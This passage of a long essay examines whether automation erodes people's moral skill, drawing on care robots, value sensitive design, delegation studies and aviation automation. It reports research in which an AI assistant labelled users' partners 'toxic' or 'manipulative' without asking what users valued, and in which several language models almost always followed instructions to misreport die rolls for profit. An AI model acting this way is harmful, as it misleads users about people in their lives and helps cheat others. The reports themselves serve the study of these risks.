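Vallor also thinks that technology could improve moral skill, although she doubts that markets and culture currently push it in that direction. *Rituals and Machines* recounts her example of robot caregivers. Caring well requires knowing what a patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts her. Caregivers learn the second part through conversation, touch and experience with many patients. A robot that did all of this would leave them nothing to learn from, but one that did only the tasks that overburden them, physically or mentally,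 could give them more time and energy for their patients.

Which of these happens depends on the work schedule as well as the robot. If a nursing home buys a lifting robot and then halves its staff, the remaining caregivers may spend less time with each resident. For this reason, *Rituals and Machines* objects to treating moral deskilling as a problem for individual users or designers, neither of whom fully controls a practice. It recommends paying more attention to what Confucian philosophers call rituals, the shared standards of conduct through which a community teaches people how to treat one another.

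### Hovd's reply: look at the institution

Sigurd Hovd, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, agrees with Vallor that moral deskilling is a danger but thinks she is wrong about where it arises. He argues that her case depends on treating military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If courage in battle is a form of ordinary courage, a reasonably decent recruit already has most of what she needs and has to learn how to apply it.

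Hovd rejects the idea of a separate military virtue for two reasons. If only war taught people to judge the conduct of war, civilians would have no basis for overseeing their armies. Most soldiers also see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone. He discusses Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also admires. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in March 1968, in which American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people, Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. He had grown up in Georgia in a family that denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that this upbringing helped prepare him, and that such a man could probably have supervised autonomous weapons too.

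This is a good objection to the claim that only battle can teach military virtue, but it doesn't refute a more modest version of Vallor's argument. Hovd accepts that people have to learn what is going on in an unfamiliar setting, and part of what they learn is moral. For example, a kind and honest new doctor may not notice that a patient is agreeing to an operation only because her husband wants it. Doctors learn to notice this at work, and automation could take away that opportunity without making anyone less kind.

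Hovd's own account starts from the fact that many skills depend on their surroundings. American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, and a player who relied on the dunk became less effective even though his body hadn't changed. Similarly, a new technology can change what a job demands of people whose character has stayed the same.

Hovd's main example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and Al-Qaeda. Drone strikes required less money, fewer personnel and less political risk than other air strikes, so the United States could carry out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that the technology itself was not unlawful, and that American forces had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this leaves out scale. Living permanently under armed drones is very different from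 experiencing an occasional air strike, and someone who reviews the strikes one at a time won't see the difference. A drone operator is also badly placed to see it, so Hovd thinks the loss of moral skill is more likely among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word here. The leaders may never have known how to judge a campaign on that scale, in which case they took on a task beyond their skill rather than losing a skill they had. Hovd also interprets a single campaign and doesn't measure anyone's judgement. But he seems right about where to look. A hospital that tests only its nurses could miss that its managers no longer hear about the cases that would make them reconsider a policy.

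Hovd sees little ethical problem with moving professionals' knowledge into technology and procedures, as long as the institution keeps it. But Vallor values the human skill for its own sake, much as people regret losing a craft even when factories make plenty of the product. A practical reason to side with Vallor is that procedures go out of date, and someone has to be able to notice when they do.

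Rebera and Wood (2025) are more optimistic about individuals. They argue that martial virtues still matter in ethical decisions in war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine, which is a reason to doubt that distance from the battlefield destroys moral skill. But a pilot who chooses targets remotely is still practising that skill, so the example is weaker evidence about weapons that choose targets themselves.

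### When a lost skill matters

People lose skills to technology all the time, often without regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They call this deskilling but do not think it makes the person less able to live by her own values. They think a lost skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, judge what is important to them, or act accordingly.

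Some of what nurses know about ethics is like knowing a route, in that software can supply it. If a screen shows which relative can legally consent for a patient, a nurse no longer needs to remember the rules, and probably nobody is worse off. It would be a more important loss if she stopped noticing that this relative frightens the patient.

The two losses differ partly in how easy it is to discover a mistake. A sailor whose GPS is wrong will often find out when the coast is not where she expected it. A nurse usually has no such check on a moral judgement, and she may be unable to recognise that the machine's answer is wrong without the skill it has replaced. Other people may also be relying on her to have that skill so that she can take over in an emergency, explain a decision to a family or object to a bad rule. A lost skill therefore matters morally when someone still needs it for one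 of these purposes and nothing else can serve that purpose. Vallor would say that it matters even when nobody needs it, but a designer can take the problem seriously without accepting that view.

### Delacroix's proposal to disturb moral habits

One response is to design decision support that gives its users moral practice. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, proposes that such systems regularly jolt users out of their moral habits. She is concerned about habits so comfortable that nothing disturbs them, and quotes G. K. Chesterton's complaint that court officials no longer see the prisoner, only "the usual man in the usual place". She does not want to abolish habit, since people need it to make sense of the world and could not be surprised without it.

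Decision support could make this worse even when it gives good advice, because people who trust it may stop doing the moral thinking themselves. Delacroix suggests several countermeasures:

- users should have to keep monitoring what the system has learned and correcting it;
- the system could present provocative, emotionally charged scenarios that make users reconsider the value choices behind its advice;
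- professionals could watch short video clips, possibly in virtual reality, that show a situation from another person's position.

She thinks the clips could help because ethical lapses in professional work usually come from failing to notice something at the edge of a case, such as a patient's vulnerable relative. In the care home, a clip might show a night from the point of view of a resident whom staff keep waking to check that she is alive. The system could then ask the nurses whether the waiting time still seems right.

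Delacroix reports no trial of any of this. Busy staff may resent the interruption, and they could get used to monthly provocations too. Someone also has to choose whose perspective the clip shows, and an emotional film can manipulate people as easily as enlighten them. Showing the clip at a staff meeting, where colleagues can disagree with it, would probably be better than showing it to one tired nurse in the middle of a shift. A clip also gives no feedback on a real decision, so it could supplement the practice Vallor has in mind but not replace it.

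### Counting delegated judgements

The largest relevant body of evidence is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A smaller model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, including how far the user delegated value judgements to the AI. Regularly asking the AI to rule on right and wrong, for example on whether the user was a good person, counted as moderate, while systematically handing over moral judgement counted as severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level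 of the human grade, though this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations involved severe delegation of value judgements. That is rare, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 such conversations. The researchers also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and for delegated personal decisions. Combining all three scales, they found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software.

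Researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations in which users delegated value judgements to an AI to a moderate or severe degree. Users most often wanted the AI to judge somebody in their lives, and many asked whether they had done wrong. The AI commonly responded by judging someone's character, and users seldom argued. In some severe cases, it called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what the user valued in a relationship.

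They also seemed to like it. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of positive ratings than average on all three scales. But ratings were well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that someone had already made a judgement or taken an action against her own values. Most users never rate anything, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less directive answer. Even so, the pattern should worry any company that relies on immediate ratings to train its models.

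These figures describe the potential for harm, not actual harm. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which can be abused but usually isn't. Someone who asks Claude whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may get the answer she would have reached anyway, or she may think it over and reject it. In the December conversations, the researchers found signs of actual harm involving actions in 0.018% of cases, such as when people sent a message the AI had written and then regretted it. They found none involving value judgements, but they could detect harm only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

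The study is even further from measuring moral skill. It defines harm by outcomes, not abilities, and it examined each conversation separately instead of following users over time. It shows that some people hand moral judgements to a machine, which is the starting point of Vallor's argument. It doesn't show that they then become worse at making those judgements themselves. Without the machine, some of these users might have asked a friend or not thought about the question at all.

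### Agreeing with a machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether an AI could change people's moral answers on the spot. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave answers they could see were wrong because everyone else in the room had given them. The 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of these, three of the four groups first heard an answer that violated generally accepted moral norms.

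One group heard it from other people on a video call, six of whom were working for the experimenters. Two other groups heard it from recordings in a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI, and for one of these groups the voice added a justification of one or two sentences. A control group heard nothing.

On the researchers' index, lower numbers mean more conformity. The group that heard a human majority averaged 1.12, the group that heard an AI with reasons averaged 1.23, and the group that heard an AI without reasons averaged 1.56. Adding reasons increased conformity to the AI by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority could be due to chance, but with only about 40 people in each group, this does not prove that the two were equally influential.

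Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group that heard people, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Many people seem to have pretended to agree with the human majority, whereas those who agreed with the AI apparently meant it, at least at the time.

The experiment doesn't show that the reasons were persuasive because they came from an AI. The human majority gave no reasons, and a person who offered the same ones might have been just as persuasive. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is also part of moral skill. It is a little worrying that one or two sentences could shift people towards answers that most would normally reject, but this was a single session with a scripted voice. The experiment did not test whether anyone's judgement was worse afterwards.

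### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do. In the first study, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

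| How the result was reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| The participant chose example data from which the machine would learn | 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the honesty rates were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected.

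In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The study found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though refusing cost them money. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the percentages may no longer hold. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task.

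These experiments measured honesty under particular conditions, not moral skill. The people who turned the dial towards profit still knew what lying was, but the dial made it easier not to think about it. The results give designers a reason to make users specify how a machine should behave as well as what it should achieve. They also show that replacing a human assistant can remove someone who might have refused to act dishonestly.

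### A model in which the population changes

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (20 November 2026), Ao and Wu describe another way a moral machine could undermine human morality. They use a mathematical model based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

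Selfish people in the model care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction, worth 3, when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Nobody can see which type the other person is. With these numbers, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if she thinks the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone defects.

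Ao and Wu then let people act through an AI agent. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect, and each side sees which kind the other has chosen. Choosing the moral AI is therefore a believable promise to cooperate, and conditional cooperators respond by cooperating too. In this example, some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI whenever they make up more than a sixth of the population. When their share is between a sixth and a half, the moral AI produces cooperation that would not otherwise occur.

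But selfish people can see the promise too, and they exploit it. According to the model's formulas, if 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, 70% of them would use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators would then earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1, not counting the extra satisfaction, compared with 1 each if everyone defected. Ao and Wu assume that the more materially successful type spreads, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth and use of the moral AI falls towards zero.

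The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one possible outcome, everybody uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then earn the same as everyone else, but in other possible outcomes they still have an advantage.

Ao and Wu call the effect evolutionary and distinguish it from an erosion of moral preferences within a person. Nobody in their model gains or loses moral skills, such as noticing a moral problem, so the model neither supports nor undermines Vallor's argument. The model is also purely theoretical, and how far real moral preferences spread through material success is an open question. But the model does suggest that protecting people's skills might not be enough if a machine also makes decent people easier to exploit.

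### A study that would measure the loss

None of these studies measured the same people's moral skill before and after long use of automation, though such a study may exist. Vallor and Hovd argue mainly from examples. Research on technology's effects on thinking in general has not gone much further. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, but only 21 dealt with AI. Those 21 relied heavily on self-reports, which are a poor guide to moral skill because people who have stopped noticing moral problems will not report missing them.

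Such a study seems feasible. Delacroix cites research on how expertise and mental workload affect how well family doctors notice signs that a child may be at risk. Noticing such signs is clearly part of moral skill, and people agree more about what a doctor should notice than about how to resolve a trolley problem.

Researchers could recruit several dozen medical practices that plan to introduce an AI system for reviewing records and flagging children at risk. Half, chosen at random, would start immediately and the rest two years later. Randomising whole practices would prevent doctors with the system from influencing colleagues without it.

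Before the study began, and every six months afterwards, each doctor would see actors playing patients, with the system switched off, to test the doctor's unaided performance. In some consultations the actor would come about something else, such as a sore throat, and mention the worrying sign only in passing. Assessors who did not know which doctors had the system would record whether the doctor noticed the sign, what she did about it, and how well she explained her decision. The cases would have to change each time but remain equally difficult.

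If Vallor is right, doctors who use the system should come to notice less than doctors who don't, and the gap should grow over time. It should be widest where the system makes most of the judgements, and narrower where doctors still make some of them and learn how they turned out. To test Hovd's account, the researchers would also need to follow the practices' managers, for example by checking whether they still discover and correct a bad safeguarding policy. Another group of practices could use the same system with Delacroix's video clips.

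The study should include trainees as well as experienced doctors. Experienced doctors might keep their skill for years after they start using the machine, so a trial that tested only them could miss that trainees never acquired the skill.

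## Finding out what a practice requires before building

A designer who wants nurses to keep practising moral skill has to find out when they practise it, and some of those occasions are easy to miss. TU Delft's *Technology made by and for professionals* describes nurses who saw their walking routes on paper and discussed what technology might do for them. One participant, a professor of nursing science, pointed out that making a bed isn't much fun, but chatting with the patient while doing it can be. An engineer working from a list of tasks could automate bed-making and unknowingly remove the conversation.

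Johnson and Noorman advise designers to consider such things early. Value sensitive design is a well-established procedure for doing so.

### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, count as a value anything that a person or group considers important in life, though they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. Designers can begin with a value, a technology or a setting. They then carry out three kinds of investigation:

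- In the conceptual investigation, they list the people who will use the system and those it will affect indirectly. They work out the benefits and harms to each group, and define the values at stake precisely enough to check a design against them.
- In the empirical investigation, they observe, interview or survey people in the setting, or run experiments. They learn how people rank values that conflict, whether people do what they say they do, and later whether a prototype works for them.
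- In the technical investigation, they study the machine itself. They look at which values its existing mechanisms help or hinder, and then design better mechanisms.

Designers repeat these investigations, because the results of one can change another. Friedman and her collaborators illustrate this with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. The researchers first defined informed consent as requiring that users receive accurate information about benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, act voluntarily, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. They then examined how two popular browsers had handled cookies since 1995. The browsers had gained more options, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain the possible harms and benefits.

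The team then modified a third browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived and users could click on it to learn more. Through evaluations during this work, the researchers found that their original definition was incomplete, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and accept or decline by rote. They therefore added a criterion that asking for consent should distract people as little as possible. A care-home alarm that asked a resident's permission before every check would probably have the same problem.

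### The care-centred version

Value sensitive design leaves designers to discover which values matter in a particular setting. For robots that help with care, van Wynsberghe specifies the main ones in advance. In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe takes four elements from the care ethicist Joan Tronto:

- attentiveness, or noticing that someone needs something;
- responsibility, or taking it upon oneself to see that the need is met;
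- competence, or meeting the need well;
- responsiveness, or the part played by the person receiving care, whose reaction shows whether the care has worked (van Wynsberghe calls this reciprocity).

The designer also has to establish where the robot will work (a hospital, a nursing home or someone's own home), which practice it will enter (such as lifting, bathing or fetching), who takes part, and whether the robot will replace the caregiver, assist her or extend her own abilities. The designer describes how the four elements appear in the practice now and how they would appear with the robot included, and compares the two.

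Van Wynsberghe insists on studying the whole practice because much of its value lies in how people carry it out. When a nurse bathes a patient, she draws the curtain for privacy, talks to him, and adjusts the water and the force she uses. The patient comes to trust her, which makes him more likely to be honest about his symptoms and to take his medicine. A robot that cleaned him well but didn't earn his trust could therefore make the rest of his care harder.

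In later work, van Wynsberghe suggests that the method could also suit service robots if they are used in a genuine care practice. Such a practice meets a need, not just a want, and involves reciprocity between the people involved.

### Lifting a patient

Van Wynsberghe's main example is a nursing-home resident who cannot get out of bed without help. Many homes already use a mechanical lift, which the nurse operates by remote control. She is in the room but does not touch the resident during the lift, and he hangs too high for eye contact while she watches the controls. The comparison therefore starts from a practice that has already lost some human contact.

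She considers two robots from Japan. RI-MAN lifts the patient by itself. HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb) is a powered frame that a nurse wears, and it takes some of the weight while the nurse lifts the patient.

| | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN lifting alone | Nurse wearing HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contact | Nurse present, but no touch or eye contact during the lift | None during the lift | Touch, eye contact and conversation remain possible |
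| Noticing how the resident is | Nurse, if the controls leave her enough attention | Robot | Nurse, with the resident's help |
| Skill in lifting | Mostly the machine's | The robot's | Shared by nurse and machine |
| Whom or what the resident learns to trust | The lift, because he trusts the nurse and the home | The robot | The nurse, as well as her equipment |
| Nurse's physical strain | Machine carries the weight | Robot carries the weight | Reduced, but the nurse still lifts |

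Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL in hospitals and nursing homes, where residents need to trust their caregivers, and suggests that RI-MAN might suit a private home. The last row of the table shows a weakness in her method. All four elements concern the resident's care, and none directly covers harm to the nurse's back. Van Wynsberghe mentions caregivers' needs in her verdict, but a designer who checked only the four elements could approve a practice that injures the staff.

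Her analysis reasons from how the machines work, and later studies have tested parts of it. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* observed two nursing facilities where staff had routinely worn HAL or a similar device for over two years, long enough for the novelty to wear off. Staff wore the devices mostly for direct care, especially when moving residents and helping them use the toilet. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, care robots reduced caregivers' pain during transfers, but the transfers took longer. The caregivers had used the robots for only one day, so some of the delay may disappear with practice.

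A third machine, Resyone, is a bed, half of which separates to become a wheelchair, so the caregiver moves the resident sideways instead of lifting him. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* tracked where a caregiver looked during transfers and found that communication improved with Resyone. This was a small case study, but it suggests that removing a physical task can give caregivers more opportunity for contact with residents, provided they stay beside the bed.

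Some residents may not want the human contact that comes with being lifted. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) distinguishes activities done for an external result from those done largely for their own sake. Lifting can be either, since one resident may see it only as a way to get to the toilet and prefer a machine to a compassionate stranger, while another may value it as one of the few times in the day when someone touches him and asks how he is. The nurse may also assess a resident's physical and neurological condition while lifting him, which somebody would have to do at another time if a robot took over.

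Because both views are reasonable, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would generally let competent residents choose, though a nursing home cannot grant every wish. They warn that the choice will not last by itself, because once a home has bought robots to save on staff, residents who want a person may find nobody available.

### Ethics work inside robotics projects

For years the care-centred method had little practical testing. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported no known empirical study that had followed it. In related work, *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues, 2022) set out to identify ethical risks and requirements at the start of a project to build a robot for hands-on nursing support.

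The ethicist de Pagter (2023) joined a project on collaborative robots, or cobots, which are robotic arms designed to work alongside people. The project's partners, from industry, universities and the non-profit sector, wanted to "democratize" cobots by making them available to lay users. They had chosen most of the project's values before he arrived, and its core members knew the controversies about robots well, so he could add little by listing ethical problems and prescribing values.

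He instead studied how an ethicist could become a useful part of such a team. He recommends paying more attention to what a project means by interdisciplinary work and to the role of ethical criticism within it. He also recommends using the ethicist's place in the team to anticipate what the technology might do. Because this is one participant's account of one project, we can't tell from it whether his presence improved the cobots, but it does show that a team can welcome an ethicist when it has already made the main value choices without one.

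For a master's thesis at Delft, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), Landuyt worked inside a robotics company and applied the care-centred method to a robot that would carry supplies through hospital and care-home corridors. Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and care staff and found that the two groups used the same words for different things. To nurses, attentiveness meant reading a patient's body and mood. One engineer described it as a sensor that raises an alarm when a patient leaves the bed.

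The engineers did care about patients. They could measure how many kilograms a robot lifts but not how a patient experiences it, so they left the second question until late in development. Landuyt also noticed that the care-centred method goes straight from describing the robot to evaluating it, with no guidance for the months of building in between. Engineers make many value choices in those months without recognising them. For example, the steering software Landuyt adapted for the robot gave smooth, predictable passing 5.5 times as much weight as progress towards the destination, using fixed numbers in the code that nurses would not have seen.

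Landuyt translated each value into a norm and then into a technical requirement. For example, responsiveness became the norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movements where it is going. The robot could slide sideways, which was efficient but hard to predict, so Landuyt made it turn before moving off.

Twenty people then compared this version with standard navigation software. Hospital participants mostly preferred the standard software in ordinary corridors because the robot kept to its lane, and they often found the new version erratic. Care-home participants preferred the new version because it moved aside for people, and they saw the standard robot's stopping and waiting as a lack of give and take. A single setting for all buildings would therefore not have suited everyone, although both groups favoured the new version in an emergency scenario.

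This result is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Participants judged short scenarios, and the study did not measure effects on patients' care. The new version often came within 45 centimetres of people, so a robot that looks considerate may not be keeping its distance. The thesis also contradicts itself. In one place it recommends that hospital robots pass close to people and care-home robots give them more room, and in another it recommends the reverse.

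Some requirements appear only once a robot is on the ward. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes a remotely operated robot on a neurology ward in Finland. People had to hold doors, call the lift and move rugs for it. It needed protective clothing, so a designer sewed mitts for its hands. In *Towards a Sociology of Healthcare Robots*, Robins, Brown and colleagues (2025) call for more attention to such "mutual labour", in which people also work for the robot. When calculating how much time a robot saves, designers should subtract the time staff spend looking after it.

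Two interview studies from 2026 asked staff what they would like robots to do. In *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, hospital nurses hoped for help with lifting heavy patients, to protect their backs. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, nursing assistants wanted robots to sort medicines and take over repetitive exercises. One said the skilled work was manageable but the physical demands sometimes were not. These hopes support a division of labour like the one van Wynsberghe favours, but none of these studies compares residents' care with a robot designed by her method to their care with an ordinary one.

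### Whose values, and which practices

Critics complain that value sensitive design doesn't tell designers which values should take priority when they conflict. Friedman and her collaborators advise treating a conflict as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two values, and bringing together the people affected when no design can serve both. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* presents the care-centred version partly as an answer to criticisms of the original method. But a designer who accepts Tronto's elements may still have to weigh attentiveness against a patient's wish to be left alone.

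Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe reply that dividing an activity into smaller parts can remove some conflicts. On a children's cancer ward, nurses collect urine to test for toxins from chemotherapy. These toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often lack the time to put on protective clothing. In the proposed design, a robot travels to the room, checks that a nurse is there, collects the sample from the toilet and returns to the nurse, who decides whether the robot should analyse the sample or take it to the laboratory. The robot does the dangerous part, while the nurse stays in touch with the patient and remains responsible for the test.

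Lifting is harder to divide in this way, so they let the resident choose. This works unless the choice burdens someone else, as when a heavy resident insists on being lifted by a person and the only nurse on duty has a bad back. The method can reveal this conflict before anyone buys a robot, but the home still has to decide whose claim comes first.

Designers may also consult the wrong people. Only two of the 20 people in Landuyt's comparison were user or support representatives, while seven were care workers and three were robotics engineers. Friedman and colleagues note that designers of medical records systems have often considered doctors and insurers but neglected patients' privacy. When people cannot take part, perhaps because of dementia, they recommend advocates. This is better than leaving residents out, but advocates can misjudge what a person wants, as relatives often do. Watching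 how residents react to a prototype could correct some of those mistakes.

The most serious objection is that the existing practice may not be worth preserving. Van Wynsberghe acknowledges in *Designing robots with care* that some caregivers abuse patients and that current care falls short of the ideal. Her method has the designer judge current practice by the same four elements as the robot, rather than treat it as the standard. Nursing homes already use the mechanical lift, for example, but it does poorly on attentiveness.

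That is a good reply as far as the resident's care is concerned. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* argues that a method focused on design cannot deal with working conditions. Paid caregivers manage their own feelings to comfort others, and employers can exploit this. If a home cut its staff after buying a lifting robot, every encounter might still pass the test, at least for a while, but the remaining nurses would be worse off. Similarly, the urine robot may not be the only way to protect nurses from toxic samples. If they handle the samples unprotected because they are short of time, hiring more nurses might also work. A designer who studies a practice honestly will sometimes have to recommend something other than a robot.

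### Putting ethics in the rules of the whole system

In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) start from the working conditions. They think computer scientists spend too much time on how a single machine should resolve a dilemma, and they ask instead whether the system around the machine is ethical. They discuss Jean Valjean, who steals bread to feed his sister's family in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Chopra and Singh blame the society that left him to choose between stealing and letting the family starve, and they don't pass judgement on the theft itself.

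In Chopra and Singh's proposal, the people with a stake in a system agree on explicit norms that set out what each party may do, must do, must not do or has the power to change. For driverless cars, an owner might be forbidden to use an uncertified car, and the manufacturer might have to install a device that safely disables such a car after an hour. The owner could still override the device by declaring an emergency. Chopra and Singh distinguish norms, which people and machines can break, from restrictions built into the technology. A workable system needs both, because someone occasionally has a good reason to break a rule.

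Accountability keeps this freedom from becoming chaos. Being accountable, in their sense, means being open to a demand to explain oneself. They describe a nurse who is not allowed to give a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription but sees that a patient's heart has stopped. If he gives the drug, he owes an explanation, even if he knows that nobody will punish him and that colleagues may praise him. A fine would not replace this accountability, because a nurse who could pay it would no longer have to explain anything. A perfect record of who did what would help, but it would not replace accountability either.

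Explanations can also lead to better norms. In another example, a lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants, although the lender broke no rule and was not negligent. The regulator finds the lender accountable but not to blame, and may then tighten the rule against discrimination and require quarterly reports on outcomes. Chopra and Singh's design provides from the start for changing norms in response to results.

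Chopra and Singh define a system *S* as ethical at time *t*, from the point of view of a set of values *V*, if and only if its outcomes align with *V* at *t*. Good rules are therefore not enough if the results are bad, and a system that is ethical today may not be next year. But the definition doesn't settle whose values count. A slaveholding society could be ethical from the slaveholders' point of view. Outsiders can condemn it by applying different values, but the definition gives no grounds for treating theirs as the right ones. Chopra and Singh also don't explain how to measure alignment, and they illustrate the concept with examples but don't test it in a working institution.

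The proposal is still useful for matters that a robot's design cannot guarantee. In the nursing home, the norms might give residents the power to refuse the lifting robot, commit the home to keeping enough staff to help those who refuse, and forbid managers to make an injured nurse lift without equipment. If the home later cut its night staff until nobody was free to help, the manager would have to explain to residents why the home had broken its commitment, even if the robot was working as its designers intended.

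## Dividing authority between people and automation in aviation

Commercial aviation comes close to the kind of system Chopra and Singh propose. Written rules define what pilots, controllers, airlines and manufacturers may and must do, and after an accident, public investigators work out what happened and recommend changes. Pilots have shared their work with automation for decades, so accident reports are some of the best evidence on what happens when people and machines both have some authority to decide.

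### Four functions a machine can take over

A single rating of the automation's authority is too coarse for a whole aircraft. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An older scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, gave a system a single level from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides and acts without regard to the person.

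Suppose an aircraft is approaching a storm. Radar detects the rain, and software predicts where the storm will be in twenty minutes. The software might then propose a route around it, and the autopilot could fly that route. An airline could buy all of this, only the radar, or everything except the choice of route. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each option first by its effects on the crew, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

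Most moral decisions belong to the choosing function, but the earlier functions can determine much of the decision. For example, if the software lists only three airports, the captain is unlikely to pick a fourth.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument about what automation leaves for people to do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where an automatic system runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest, and they now get less practice at them.

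An operator who has only been watching a plant loses some of her skill at controlling it. She may overcorrect and set its output swinging, where a practised operator would change it smoothly with a few adjustments. Her knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. When she has to take over, she may not know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

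Watching the machine is no easier. After about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A computer may also weigh more factors than the operator can, and do it faster. She can then only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the plant installed the computer because her judgement was not good enough.

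Bainbridge also anticipated Vallor's worry about later generations of supervisors, who in this case will never have run the plant by hand.

She thought a reliable automatic response was essential for failures that unfold within seconds. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she recommended regular practice, in simulators if necessary, and automatic systems that fail obviously. Very reliable systems may need the most investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

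Most of the paper is reasoning, with a few studies in support. The accidents below show how particular divisions of authority failed, but they are not evidence that pilots would do better alone. Commercial flying has become much safer as automation has spread.

### Überlingen: two orders at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each unit instructs its own crew to climb or descend. TCAS therefore gathers and analyses the information and selects the manoeuvre, but the pilots carry it out.

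One controller in Zurich was handling the airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that should have warned him of a conflict. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

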